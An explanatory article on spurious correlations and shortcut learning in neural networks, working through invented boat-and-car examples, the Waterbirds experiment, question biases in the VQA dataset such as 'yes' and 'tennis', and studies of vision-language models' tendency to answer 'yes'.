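# Spurious correlations in deep learning models: the "yes", "tennis" and "cat" cases and others like them

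## What a spurious correlation is and how a classifier comes to use one

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in a particular dataset, although the feature is not what makes the answer correct. For example, photographs of boats usually show water, so a program trained on them can score well by detecting water, but it will then misidentify a boat on a trailer. Three of the best-known cases in neural networks are the answer "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a", the answer "tennis" to questions about sport, and the label "contradiction" for sentences that mention a cat. These cases are often taken to show that neural networks do not rely on the features that make an answer true, but how well they support that conclusion depends on how the networks learn and how researchers test them.

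The word "spurious" comes from statistics, where it describes a correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the amount of light at night. The two correlate, but changing the tide would not change the light. The phase of the moon explains the correlation better.

### Training and testing

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, its labels. Nobody writes its rules by hand. An engineer collects examples with the correct label attached to each and picks a model, which for a neural network means a very long formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Given an input, the model outputs a probability for every label. A loss function turns that output into a penalty, and the usual one for classification (cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm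 of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. So a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Training means adjusting the numbers, a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the penalty averaged over all the examples:

average loss = (1/n) × the sum of loss(model output for example i, label of example i), over the n examples

Before training, the engineer sets aside a random part of the collection as a test set. Because the split is random, both parts share the same statistics. A model that has merely memorised its training examples does badly on the test, since memorised answers don't help with new examples. But the test doesn't detect a bad rule that happens to work in both parts.

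### Boats and cars

In an invented collection of 500 boat photographs and 500 car photographs, water is visible in 475 of the boat photographs and 25 of the car photographs. The rule "water means boat, no water means car" correctly classifies 475 boats and 475 cars, or 95% of the collection. It also gets about 95% right on a test set from the same source, but it labels every boat in a car park as a car if no water is in view.

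Training would find this rule because it greatly lowers the loss. A model that ignores the picture and gives each label a probability of one half has an average loss of about 0.69. A model that detects only water, and puts 95% on the label that the water suggests, has an average loss of about 0.20, which is roughly 70% lower, without using any information about hulls or wheels. Nothing in the procedure requires the model to use hulls or wheels, since it receives pictures and labels but, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) stresses, no account of what defines each category.

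About three quarters of the remaining loss of 0.20 comes from the 50 exceptions (the boats without water and the cars with it), so training keeps adjusting the model to fit them. The model can do this by learning what boats look like or by memorising the 50 photographs, which is easy for a large network. Memorising lowers the training loss just as well, but it doesn't help the model recognise a new boat in a car park.

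A network can learn to use water before shape, even though shape is also in every picture. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to training on average loss, which favours whichever correlated feature is easier to learn, and to networks' general tendency towards simple patterns. Which feature is easier depends on the design of the network and the training procedure as well as on the pictures. It also depends on noise. A boat may be tiny, half hidden or seen end-on while the sea fills half the frame, and in a collection of such pictures water can be the more dependable clue.

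Tuning a model for a better test score can increase its use of a spurious feature. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which is commonly used to improve performance on new data. They proved that the penalty strength with the lowest test loss falls in a range where the model's use of the spurious feature is above zero and still rises as the penalty gets stronger. Choosing the penalty that scores best on test data from the same source as the training data therefore leads to some use of the spurious feature. The proof covers linear models and idealised data. Their experiments on coloured digits and small photographs support the analysis but don't establish that it holds for large networks.

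### Correlation, shortcut, core feature

A spurious correlation is a property of the dataset, here the split of 475 against 25. A shortcut is a trained model's decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. A core feature is one that makes the label correct, here the shape of the vehicle.

The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They defined shortcuts by results, as rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more demanding conditions. In practice this mostly picks out the same rules. (Researchers have also proposed formal definitions of spuriousness, and these disagree on hard cases.)

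Which features are core depends on the task. If the task were to tell whether a photograph was taken at sea, the water would be the core feature and the boat would be the spurious one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also separates correlations by origin. Some exist in the world. Boats are mostly on water, so even a perfectly representative collection of photographs would contain that correlation. Others come from how people gathered the data, for example when one photographer supplied all the boat pictures and signed them. More careful collection can remove this second kind.

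### Three claims and the evidence for each

People who discuss these failures tend to run together three claims:

1. The correlation is in the data.
2. The trained model uses it.
3. The model fails to use the core feature.

Counting is enough for claim 1. Someone goes through the photographs and tallies water against label, and no neural network need exist.

Claim 2 is about a particular model, and it takes an experiment on that model's input. The experimenter changes the water, leaves the rest alone and looks at whether the output moves. Bombari and Mondelli put this into a formula. They split an image into a core part x (the boat) and a spurious part y (its blue background), and replace the boat with an unrelated object x̃, such as a truck. Then they measure

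C = Cov( f(x̃, y), g )

where f is the model's output on the altered image and g is the label of the original one. The truck carries no information about the boat, so if the output still leans towards "boat", the background is responsible. If the model does not rely on the background at all, C is zero.

To test claim 3, the experimenter has to keep the water fixed and change the vehicle. If the output never changes with the vehicle, the claim stands. A shifted test set, in which water is equally common with boats and cars, can also test the claim, because a model that relies only on water will fall to 50% accuracy on it. Geirhos and colleagues showed this kind of failure in a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures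 of the same kind very well. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy dropped to chance, so as far as the test could show, it had learned location and nothing about shape.

Claim 2 does not follow from claim 1, because a model may ignore an available correlation. Claim 3 does not follow from claim 2, because a model can use water and shape together and can rely on one more than the other.

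A high score on a test set from the same source as the training data doesn't show which feature a model uses. Suppose one model uses only water, and another uses only shape but misclassifies about one photograph in twenty, whatever the background. On a test set with the same make-up as the training collection, they might score as follows.

| Test photographs | Number | Right by water alone | Right by shape alone |
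|---|---|---|---|
| Boats with water | 475 | 475 | 451 |
| Boats without water | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| Cars without water | 475 | 475 | 451 |
| Cars with water | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |

On the 50 exceptions, the shape model gets 48 right and the water model gets none. On the other 950 photographs, the water model gets 48 more right than the shape model, so their overall accuracy is the same.

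Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment that comes close to this table in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set stood in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of forest. They then trained a standard image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They reported its accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background, and its average accuracy weighted to match the training set, which is in effect a same-source score. A rule that used only the background would get 95% on that average and zero on the worst combination.

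After one pass through the training data, the network averaged 93.8% accuracy but got only 6.7% on the worst combination of bird and background, which is nearly what it would get by classifying by background alone. After 300 passes, it averaged 97.3% and got 60.0% on the worst combination. To reach 60%, the network must be using some information from the bird, so claim 3 is false of it if stated without qualification. The large remaining gap suggests that it still uses the background too. The same network classified all the training photographs correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had probably learned the exceptions partly by memorizing them.

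### The VQA dataset

Several of the well-known cases come from the same visual question answering (VQA) dataset. VQA is the task of answering a written question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the open-ended form of the task and the dataset, which contains 204,721 photographs from COCO, a public collection of scenes with several objects in each, and 50,000 clip-art scenes.

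For every image, three paid online workers each wrote one question. The instructions described a "smart robot" that could already recognise objects, scenes and expressions, and each worker had to stump it with a question that any human could easily answer from the picture. The question also had to require the image. This gave 614,163 questions about the photographs. The "yes" case begins with the way these questions were written, because the workers could see the picture as they wrote and people tend to ask about things they can see.

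Ten other workers then looked at the image and answered each question in a brief phrase. Nearly nine in ten answers were a single word, which made it practical to treat the task as classification. Agrawal and colleagues had their own models choose among the 1,000 most frequent answers, which covered about 83% of the answers in the training and validation data. The question and photograph together are the input, and "yes", "2" and "tennis" are labels in the same way as "boat" and "car".

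Since people disagree, the score gives partial credit. If n of the ten people gave exactly the model's answer, then

accuracy = min( n / 3, 1 )

after a clean-up that ignores capitals, punctuation and articles. Three matching people are enough for full marks under the formula. The official scoring tool is slightly stricter, because it leaves out each of the ten people in turn, applies the formula to the other nine and averages the results. With n = 3, seven of those ten rounds give full marks and three give two thirds, which comes to 90%. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, list the outcomes: 100% for four or more people, 90% for three, 60% for two and 30% for one.

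They also point out that an answer can earn full marks when most people gave a different one. If six people say "no" and four say "yes", both answers score 100%, so a model can guess either one and get full marks. When the ten answers vary widely, no answer gets full marks. People looking at the photographs scored 83.30% by this measure, which is a better benchmark for a model than 100%.

The dataset uses COCO's split, with 123,287 images for training and validation and 81,434 for testing. Workers wrote the test questions under the same instructions as the training questions, so the same habits appear in both. A score on this test, like the 95% for the boats, is therefore measured on data from the same source as the training data. According to the VQA project's website, the full dataset came out in October 2015 and a second version, with balanced images, in April 2017.

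## Answering "yes" to questions about images

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy on those questions in the original VQA dataset. This fixed rule ignores the image and the rest of the question, so its score shows that the opening words and the answer "yes" are correlated in the data. It does not show whether any trained model uses that correlation.

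Other openings also predict the answer. Questions that start "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time, and questions that start "Is the man standing" have the answer "no" 69% of the time. Goyal and colleagues use these two examples to argue that equal totals of "yes" and "no" would not solve the problem. If nearly all the clock questions in a dataset had the answer "yes" and nearly all the standing questions had the answer "no", the dataset could contain equal numbers of each answer and most answers could still be guessed from the question alone. To prevent this, P(answer | question) needs to be even, not just P(answer).

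### Why "yes" is usually right

Goyal and colleagues trace this to the workers' habit of asking about things they could see. They call it visual priming bias and credit Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, with pointing it out. Someone looking at a picture of a clock tower might ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?", but hardly anyone would think to ask that about a photograph of a beach.

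The question is therefore evidence about the picture. In an invented example, 10,000 people each look at a different photograph, and 500 of the photographs contain a clock. Of the 500 people looking at those photographs, 50 ask whether there is a clock, and so does one of the other 9,500. The answer to 50 of these 51 questions, or 98%, is "yes", although 95% of the photographs have no clock.

Sometimes the same habit favours "no". In the clip-art part of VQA, 22 questions began "Are there leaves on", and always answering "no" scored 98.18% on them. Zhang and colleagues explain that people ask this only when a tree has no leaves. People seem to ask about whatever stands out, which is usually something present but can be something missing. A few "no" answers came instead from limits of the clip-art library. It had no rain or open doors, so the answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no".

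### Askers who could not see the picture

If seeing the picture causes the lean towards "yes", the answers should lean that way less when the person asking can't see it. In *Visual Dialog*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016) built a dataset that allows this comparison, using photographs from COCO, as VQA did. They paired paid online workers in a live chat. One worker saw a photograph and its caption, while the other saw only the caption and asked ten questions to imagine the scene better. The first release covered about 123,000 photographs and 1.2 million questions with answers.

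"Yes" makes up 61.40% of the yes/no answers in VQA and 46.96% in Visual Dialog. The difference is in the direction expected from visual priming.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, because other things also changed. VQA's workers were trying to stump a robot, while these workers were trying to picture a scene. The caption had already told them about the main objects, so they had little reason to ask whether those were there, and that alone would remove many questions with the answer "yes". The yes/no share also leaves out replies like "I can't tell". The comparison supports the explanation, but we can't attribute all 14 points to whether the asker saw the picture.

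In a pilot, Das and colleagues had shown the askers a heavily blurred photograph instead of the caption. The askers still asked about what they could see, with questions like "What is the pink patch at the bottom right?"

### The 68% and 78% figures

Zhang and colleagues also report that always answering "yes" is correct for 68% of VQA's binary questions (those whose answer is "yes" or "no"), and that a neural network given the question without the image gets more than 78% right. These often-quoted figures appear in their introduction next to statistics about photographs, but they match the results for clip-art scenes, where the exact scores are 68.67% and 78.90%.

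A very simple program scores 75.11%, between the constant "yes" and the network. It looks at the first four words of a question and gives the answer that was most common after those words in the training set. So the opening words alone are enough to gain nearly two thirds of the network's advantage over a constant "yes". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network gains the rest by picking up on meaningful words later in the question.

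The 68.67% differs from the 61.40% in the Visual Dialog paper partly because the two figures measure different things. The 61.40% is the share of yes/no answers that are "yes". The 68.67% is a score under VQA's partial-credit formula, which can give "yes" full marks even when most of the ten people said "no". This can raise the score of a constant answer considerably. On a test set that Zhang and colleagues built to have nearly equal numbers of both answers, always saying "no" still scored 63.85%. The pictures also differ, and VQA's clip-art scenes drew different questions from its photographs. The published figures don't show how much of the seven-point gap comes from the scoring and how much from the pictures.

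### Editing the picture until the answer changes

The 78.90% comes from a trained network that had no picture to use. Zhang and colleagues wanted to find out whether a network given the picture still relies on the question, so they needed pictures for which the question alone did not predict the answer. They used clip art because anyone can edit it. The library had 20 human figures with movable limbs, 31 animals and 99 other objects.

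They started with 24,396 yes/no questions for training and 12,321 for testing. For about half of these, they showed a worker the scene and the question and asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", the worker could drag the sun into open sky. The instructions were to try changing expressions and poses first, then to move objects, and only then to add or remove them. The question also had to still make sense after the change, so a worker couldn't delete the woman from a scene if the question asked whether she was sitting on a couch.

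Workers gave up on 2,137 scenes because the library lacked what they needed, and produced 15,623 new ones. Ten more people then answered the question for each new test scene. About a fifth of the scenes in the new test set still had no partner with the opposite answer, mostly because the ten people disagreed with the worker who had made the change.

Zhang and colleagues then trained three networks, each once on the original scenes and once on the balanced set. One network received only the question. Another also received a description of the whole scene, and the last received a description centred on the objects that the question mentions. These descriptions listed objects, positions and poses taken directly from the clip art, so the networks didn't have to recognise anything from pixels. The original training set had roughly 22,000 examples, and the balanced one had roughly 20,000.

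| Input to the network | Training scenes | Score on original test | Score on balanced test | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Original | 78.90% | 65.98% | 0% |
| Question and whole scene | Original | 78.49% | 65.89% | 3.20% |
| Question and relevant objects | Original | 79.20% | 68.08% | 9.84% |
| Question only | Balanced | 60.80% | 63.33% | 0% |
| Question and whole scene | Balanced | 69.19% | 71.03% | 23.13% |
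| Question and relevant objects | Balanced | 72.80% | 74.65% | 34.73% |

Image information made almost no difference to the scores of networks trained and tested on the original scenes. Adding the whole scene lowered the score by 0.4 points, and adding the relevant objects raised it by 0.3.

On the balanced test, the same networks lost between 11 and 13 points and ended up close to the 63.85% that always answering "no" scores. The question-only network lost 13 points, and because it never receives the images, its loss can only come from the changed link between questions and answers. For the networks that do receive images, part of the loss could also come from the edited scenes being harder to tell apart, since they differ only in small details.

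The last column of the table is the most direct test. A network gets credit for a pair only if it correctly answers "yes" for one scene and "no" for the other. A network without the picture gives both scenes the same answer, so it fails every time. Tossing a coin for each scene would get 25% of the pairs right. The whole-scene network trained on the original data got 3.20%, so it almost certainly gave the same answer to both scenes in the great majority of pairs.

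This comes close to showing that the network fails to use the core feature, here the contents of the scene, but 3.20% and 9.84% are above zero. The result also depends on the training data. After training on the balanced set, the same two designs got 23.13% and 34.73% of the pairs right, so they were capable of using the scene. With the original data, using it barely lowered the training loss. Even after balanced training, both designs failed on most pairs, and Zhang and colleagues saw a lot of room for improvement.

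Workers can't move the objects in a photograph, so Goyal and colleagues later extended the method to photographs by having workers pick a similar photograph with a different answer to the same question.

### The "yes" bias in vision-language models

Most recent systems for answering questions about images are vision-language models, which join an image network to a large language model trained on text. Their training usually ends with instruction tuning on example requests about images paired with good responses. These models have a reputation for answering "yes" too often. They learn from far more than VQA, and the evidence that this tendency has the same cause as the VQA shortcut is mixed.

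Much of vision-language models' reputation for answering "yes" comes from POPE, a test that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 500 COCO photographs and asked six questions about each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Three of the six objects were in the photograph and three were not, so "yes" was right exactly half the time. The questions came from a template, so they didn't depend on what a person happened to notice in the photograph.

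Three of the five models tested, mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to between 95% and 100% of the questions. All three were early models of their kind. The other two, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, answered "yes" to between 55% and 69%.

POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

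F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always says "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. The three lopsided models scored between 0.667 and 0.687. As with the 87% for "Do you see a", a fixed answer would do about as well, even though the scores can look like moderate skill.

The lean towards "yes" raised models' scores on VQA because the same habit shaped the training and test questions. But it lowers their scores on POPE, so the models must have learned it in training.

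Li, Du and colleagues also varied how they chose the absent objects: at random, from objects common in the whole collection, or from objects that usually appear together with something in the photograph. InstructBLIP's share of "yes" answers rose from 55% to 63% to 69%, in that order. In every version it said "yes" to about 94% of the objects that were present, so the increase came from saying "yes" to absent ones. This looks more like the boats and the water than the VQA case, because the model responds to a link between the scene and the object, while the words "Is there a" are the same in every question. For the three models that said "yes" to nearly everything, the test can't show whether they were responding to the scene or to the wording.

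### How an evaluator reads off "yes"

LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, splits its answers between "yes" and "no" much more evenly on POPE. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) found in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* that the measured split depends on how the evaluator reads the model's answers.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score before it picks one. An evaluator can therefore compare the scores of "yes" and "no" instead of reading the generated text. But the vocabulary contains several versions of each word, with or without a capital letter and with or without a space in front. Across 9,000 POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5 always answered with the capitalized versions that start with a space. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at a readout that compares the lower-case versions without a space, which the model never produced.

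On the questions about objects that usually go together, this readout counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes", so the model appeared to say "yes" 76.0% of the time. Counting all the versions of each word gave 45.2%. The same outputs would therefore show a strong lean towards "yes" by one measure and a slight lean towards "no" by the other.

None of the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed states which readout it used, so nobody knows how many published results this affects. Their own measurements used a compressed version of the model, so they are hard to compare with others. The original POPE study avoided this fault by matching words in the generated text, but that method can also fail. When Jayakumar and Thilak searched InstructBLIP's output for the first "yes" or "no", they got an F1 of 0.667 on every version of the test, which is the score for always answering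 "yes". Comparing token scores properly gave an F1 between 0.82 and 0.88. A "yes" rate near 100% can therefore come from the evaluator's code as well as from the model, though there is no evidence that the 2023 results are wrong.

### Tracing the bias to training data

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, looked for the cause in the training data. They took 500 photographs from COCO's training set, which is widely used to train these models, and covered one object in each with a black patch. Then they showed models the original and altered photographs and asked whether the object was there.

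LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, answered "yes" for 95% of the visible objects and 51% of the covered ones. Most of the other models did better, but still answered "yes" for about a third of the covered objects. The results for the Qwen2-VL family are harder to generalize from. Accuracy on covered objects fell as model size increased, from 94.2% with 2 billion parameters to 77.8% with 7 billion and 64.2% with 72 billion. The smallest model also leaned slightly towards "no" overall.

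Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models learned shallow associations from their training data. That is plausible, but covering an object leaves its surroundings visible. A model may answer "yes" to a covered keyboard because that photograph was in its training data, or because there is a monitor and a mouse next to the patch. The second reason would apply equally to a photograph that was not in the training data. A keyboard is also a reasonable guess for what is under the patch, although "yes" is the wrong answer to the question.

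They also trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to tell whether an object was present. The classifiers were correct for 95% or more of the altered photographs, while the model's own answers were correct for 81%. So the information that the object was missing had reached the late layers, but the final step that turns activations into words didn't make full use of it. Retraining only that step, about 2% of the parameters, reduced false mentions of objects in models of several sizes. The bias may still have started elsewhere, because retraining the last step can also compensate for errors made earlier.

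The link to the VQA case would be more direct if most yes/no questions in the training data had the answer "yes". Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, attribute the bias to this kind of imbalance, citing earlier work that most of the instructions in LLaVA's tuning data are affirmative. They built 30,000 pairs of a good response and a subtly wrong one, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" among the yes/no questions, and trained several models to prefer the good response. Afterwards the models tended to say "no" more often than "yes" on NaturalBench, a set of questions designed to be difficult for such models.

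The result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. The new training changed much more than the balance of answers, and Wadhawan and colleagues credit better perception and reasoning. Balanced data should also have removed the lean toward "yes", but these models ended up leaning toward "no".

### Shifting the model's attention

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, intervened directly on the models' computation. At each layer, a language model computes attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. The researchers divided the input into the image, the user's question, and the "system" part, which is everything before the image, such as general instructions and a marker for the start of the text. Earlier studies had found that the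 system part often gets more than 70% of the attention, although it contains little information about the task.

In the last 8 of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they moved all of the system part's weight to the image and the question, in proportion to the weight each already had. For example, weights of 0.7 for the system part, 0.1 for the image and 0.2 for the question would become 0, 0.33 and 0.67. They tested the model before and after this change on six sets of yes/no questions.

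| Test | "Yes" is right | Model says "yes", before | Model says "yes", after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34.1% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 83.7% | 88.4% |
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% | 59.6% | 45.6% | 53.3% |
| NaturalBench | 50.0% | 85.7% | 66.7% | 60.2% | 66.0% |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0% | 92.0% | 85.7% | 57.5% | 62.8% |
| Winoground | 50.0% | 95.4% | 75.4% | 53.4% | 57.9% |
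| MME | 50.0% | 42.3% | 29.0% | 79.0% | 72.8% |

In the "before" column, the same model answers "yes" to 95% of the questions in Winoground and 42% of those in MME, although "yes" is correct for half the questions in both. A fixed habit of saying "yes" can't explain this difference. Winoground asks about captions that differ only in word order, while many MME questions ask whether a picture shows a particular landmark, film or kind of scene. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model uses a coarse impression of the input and defaults to "yes" when that impression doesn't settle the question.

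The intervention made the model say "yes" less often on all six tests. Accuracy rose on the five where the model had said "yes" too often and fell on MME, where it had said "yes" too rarely. Anything that generally made the model more likely to say "no" could produce a similar pattern, so the gains in accuracy don't prove that the model now makes better use of the details.

The results count against the idea that these models say "yes" simply because they pay too little attention to the image. On HallusionBench, giving all of the system part's attention to the image raised accuracy to 51.5%, but giving it all to the question raised it to 58.0%. Similarly, Jayakumar and Thilak found that wrong answers went with more attention to the image than right ones in a sample of 3,000 POPE questions.

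Chan and colleagues also ran the unmodified model on POPE, where it answered "yes" to 57.9% of the questions about objects that usually appear together. That rate is between the 76.0% and 45.2% that Jayakumar and Thilak got from their two readouts. All of these image studies used openly available models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and they don't show whether the leading systems of 2026 have the same tendency.

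### Language models without images

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question asserts, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Estimates put the effect at around 10%. If language models had learned this tendency from human text, the tendency of vision-language models to answer "yes" could have come mostly from the language model inside them rather than from the image data.

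Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five language models on nine tasks with legal texts, asking each question in several ways. A neutral version might ask whether a clause is valid or void, while a yes/no version might ask whether it is valid. A model with acquiescence bias would answer "yes" to the yes/no version more often than it answered "valid" to the neutral one.

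In English the opposite happened. Every model said "no" more often than it had chosen the corresponding option in the neutral version, with increases of 31% to 203%. GPT-4o's count rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394. A tendency to disagree doesn't explain this. When Braun asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version.

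In German and Polish, whether the count of "no" rose or fell depended on the model. Switching to yes/no questions in German raised the count by 132% for Llama-3.1-8B and lowered it by 24% for GPT-4o. In Polish, the count fell by 29% for Llama-3.1-8B and rose more than sixfold for Gemma, from a low starting point. Tjuatja and colleagues had found no consistent pattern even in English, in an earlier and much smaller test that Braun set out to improve on.

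Braun tested only legal texts, used one wording for each version of a question, and did not test the language models used in LLaVA-1.5. But if all language models had a tendency to agree, it should have appeared somewhere in these results, and it didn't. The bias toward "yes" in vision-language models therefore more likely comes from their training on images and instructions.

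## Answering "tennis" to questions about sport

Goyal and colleagues found that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions in the original VQA dataset that begin "What sport is", and "2" is the correct answer to 39% of those that begin "How many". Like the 87% for "Do you see a", these figures describe correlations in the data, not the behaviour of a trained model.

The correlation with "tennis" is much weaker than the one with "yes", since always answering "tennis" would be wrong 59% of the time. It probably also has a different origin, and the choice of photographs is a more likely source than the workers' habit of asking about visible things. People can ask "What sport is this?" about both tennis courts and ski slopes, so that habit doesn't obviously favour one sport. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, remark that the photographs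 in VQA show a surprising number of people surfing and playing Wii, a video game console. If the collection also has many photographs of tennis, "tennis" will be a common answer regardless of the workers' habits.

A trained network that uses the correlation should answer "tennis" too often when the picture shows another sport, so its errors are more informative than its total number of "tennis" answers. The total wouldn't show whether the network uses the correlation, because a network that recognised every sport perfectly would also answer "tennis" 41% of the time.

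It can do this without ignoring the picture. In an invented example, a blurred photograph shows someone swinging something, and it fits baseball twice as well as tennis. If "tennis" is correct for 41% of sport questions and "baseball" for 10%, the odds of tennis against baseball are

(41 / 10) × (1 / 2) ≈ 2

so "tennis" is the better guess. Training rewards this guess because it is right more often on photographs from the same source. If a sharp photograph fits baseball a thousand times better, the same calculation favours baseball. Researchers use the term "language prior" for what the wording of a question alone tells a model about the likely answer. A model can rely on its language prior a little or a lot, depending on how clear a picture has to be before it changes the answer.

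### Cutting the question short and changing the picture

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tested three networks trained on the VQA dataset. One worked from a single summary of the whole picture. The other two, HieCoAtt and MCB, used attention, which let them give some regions more weight than others. MCB had won the 2016 VQA Challenge.

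| Network | Accuracy | Same answer after half the question | Questions with one answer for at least half the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 54.13% | 40% | 56% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.02% | 49% | 42% |
| MCB | 60.36% | 45% | 40% |

For the third column, the researchers gave each network the picture and the first half of the question, then compared its answer with the one it gave to the whole question. The two answers matched 40% to 49% of the time. With half the question, the networks kept 67% to 74% of their full accuracy. On yes/no questions, HieCoAtt reached its full accuracy after the first few words.

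The second half of a question therefore often makes no difference to the answer. This doesn't show that the picture makes no difference, because the networks had it throughout. The network without attention correctly answered "grass" to "What type of surface is the man standing on?" as soon as it had the first four words, and a person looking at the photograph could have done the same. A person could probably guess the rest of many questions that begin "What sport" just as easily.

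For the last column, the researchers checked how often each network repeated an answer when the question stayed the same but the picture changed. They used the 263 questions that appear with at least 25 images each in the validation set. The network without attention gave the same answer for at least half the images on 56% of these questions, compared with 42% and 40% for the two networks with attention.

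Giving the same answer for many images is sometimes right. In VQA, people ask "What covers the ground?" when they are looking at snow, so a network can answer "snow" every time and be correct. Agrawal and colleagues looked at questions for which a network gave the same answer to 50% to 55% of the images. The three networks scored 56%, 60% and 73% on these questions, each above its overall accuracy. So repetition alone isn't a sign of failure, and on this dataset it seems to help.

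They also compared the influence of the two inputs more directly, by replacing either the picture or the question with an average over many examples and then restoring the original. Restoring the question changed about 40% more answers than restoring the picture. The question therefore influenced the networks more, but the picture had some influence too.

The networks were also less accurate when the correct answer was further in meaning from the answers to the most similar training examples, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.62. For example, the network without attention got the colour of some green safety cones wrong. It had seen nearly the same question in training, but the cones in those examples were orange. A network that answers "tennis" when shown another sport would be making the same kind of mistake.

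Agrawal and colleagues add that this behaviour is in some sense "correct", because the training objective rewards a network for capturing the statistics of the dataset, and the 41% is one of those statistics. If they are right, a network that favours "tennis" has learned what its training rewarded, and correcting it requires different data or a different kind of network, both of which researchers later tried.

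### Pairs of similar photographs

Goyal and colleagues changed the data to pair each question with two similar photographs that had different answers. The clip-art experiment had created such pairs by editing scenes. Goyal and colleagues instead used VGGNet, an image-recognition network, to find the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A worker looked at these 24, along with the question and its answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph.

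For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photograph. In some cases the object was so small that the similar photographs didn't contain it, and in others, different answers were rare, as with "What color is the banana?" For about 9% of the questions, the ten people's most common answer was the same as for the first photograph.

VQA v2, the resulting dataset, is more balanced than the original, but not perfectly so. "Baseball" became slightly more common than "tennis" as an answer to "what sport" questions. Both became less dominant, and answers such as "frisbee", "skiing" and "surfing" became more common. The average entropy of the answers to each type of question, which measures how evenly they are spread, rose by 56%.

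Goyal and colleagues trained networks on the original data and tested them on both the original and the balanced validation sets. They then retrained the networks on a balanced training set about the same size as the original.

| Network | Trained on original, tested on original | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained on balanced, tested on balanced | Share of the fall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
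| Question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 41.47% | 1% |
| No attention | 54.40% | 47.56% | 49.23% | 24% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.09% | 50.31% | 51.88% | 23% |
| MCB | 60.36% | 54.22% | 56.08% | 30% |

MCB lost 6.14 points on the balanced test, and retraining recovered 1.86 of them, or 30%. The other two networks that receive the picture recovered about a quarter of their losses. The question-only network recovered almost nothing, which makes sense because balancing reduces what the question alone can predict.

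The accuracy that MCB regained is good evidence of a shortcut. The network's design, the test and the approximate amount of training data stayed the same, so the original data must have led MCB to use pictures less well than it could have. When trained on the full balanced set, MCB reached 59.14% and recovered 80% of the drop. However, that set is about twice as large, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of balanced data from that of more data.

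MCB still didn't recover 4.28 points with balanced data of equal size. Some of the original score presumably came from lucky guesses, which the balanced test rewards less often. Retraining can't recover those points unless it also makes the network better at reading pictures. The new photographs may also be harder, like the edited clip-art scenes, and Goyal and colleagues point out that the two photographs in a pair look very similar to image networks. Workers also wrote each question for the first photograph, so it may be a less natural question about the second. The published results don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

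VQA sorts questions into yes/no questions, number questions and "other", which includes questions about sport. MCB's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 81.20% to 70.40%, and retraining on equal-sized balanced data raised it to 74.89%. On "other" questions, its accuracy fell only from 51.19% to 47.90%, then slightly further to 47.43% after retraining. HieCoAtt lost 3.59 points on "other" questions and recovered only 0.15 of them. The evidence for a shortcut from this comparison therefore comes mainly from yes/no and number questions. For questions like those about sport, harder photographs could explain most of the fall.

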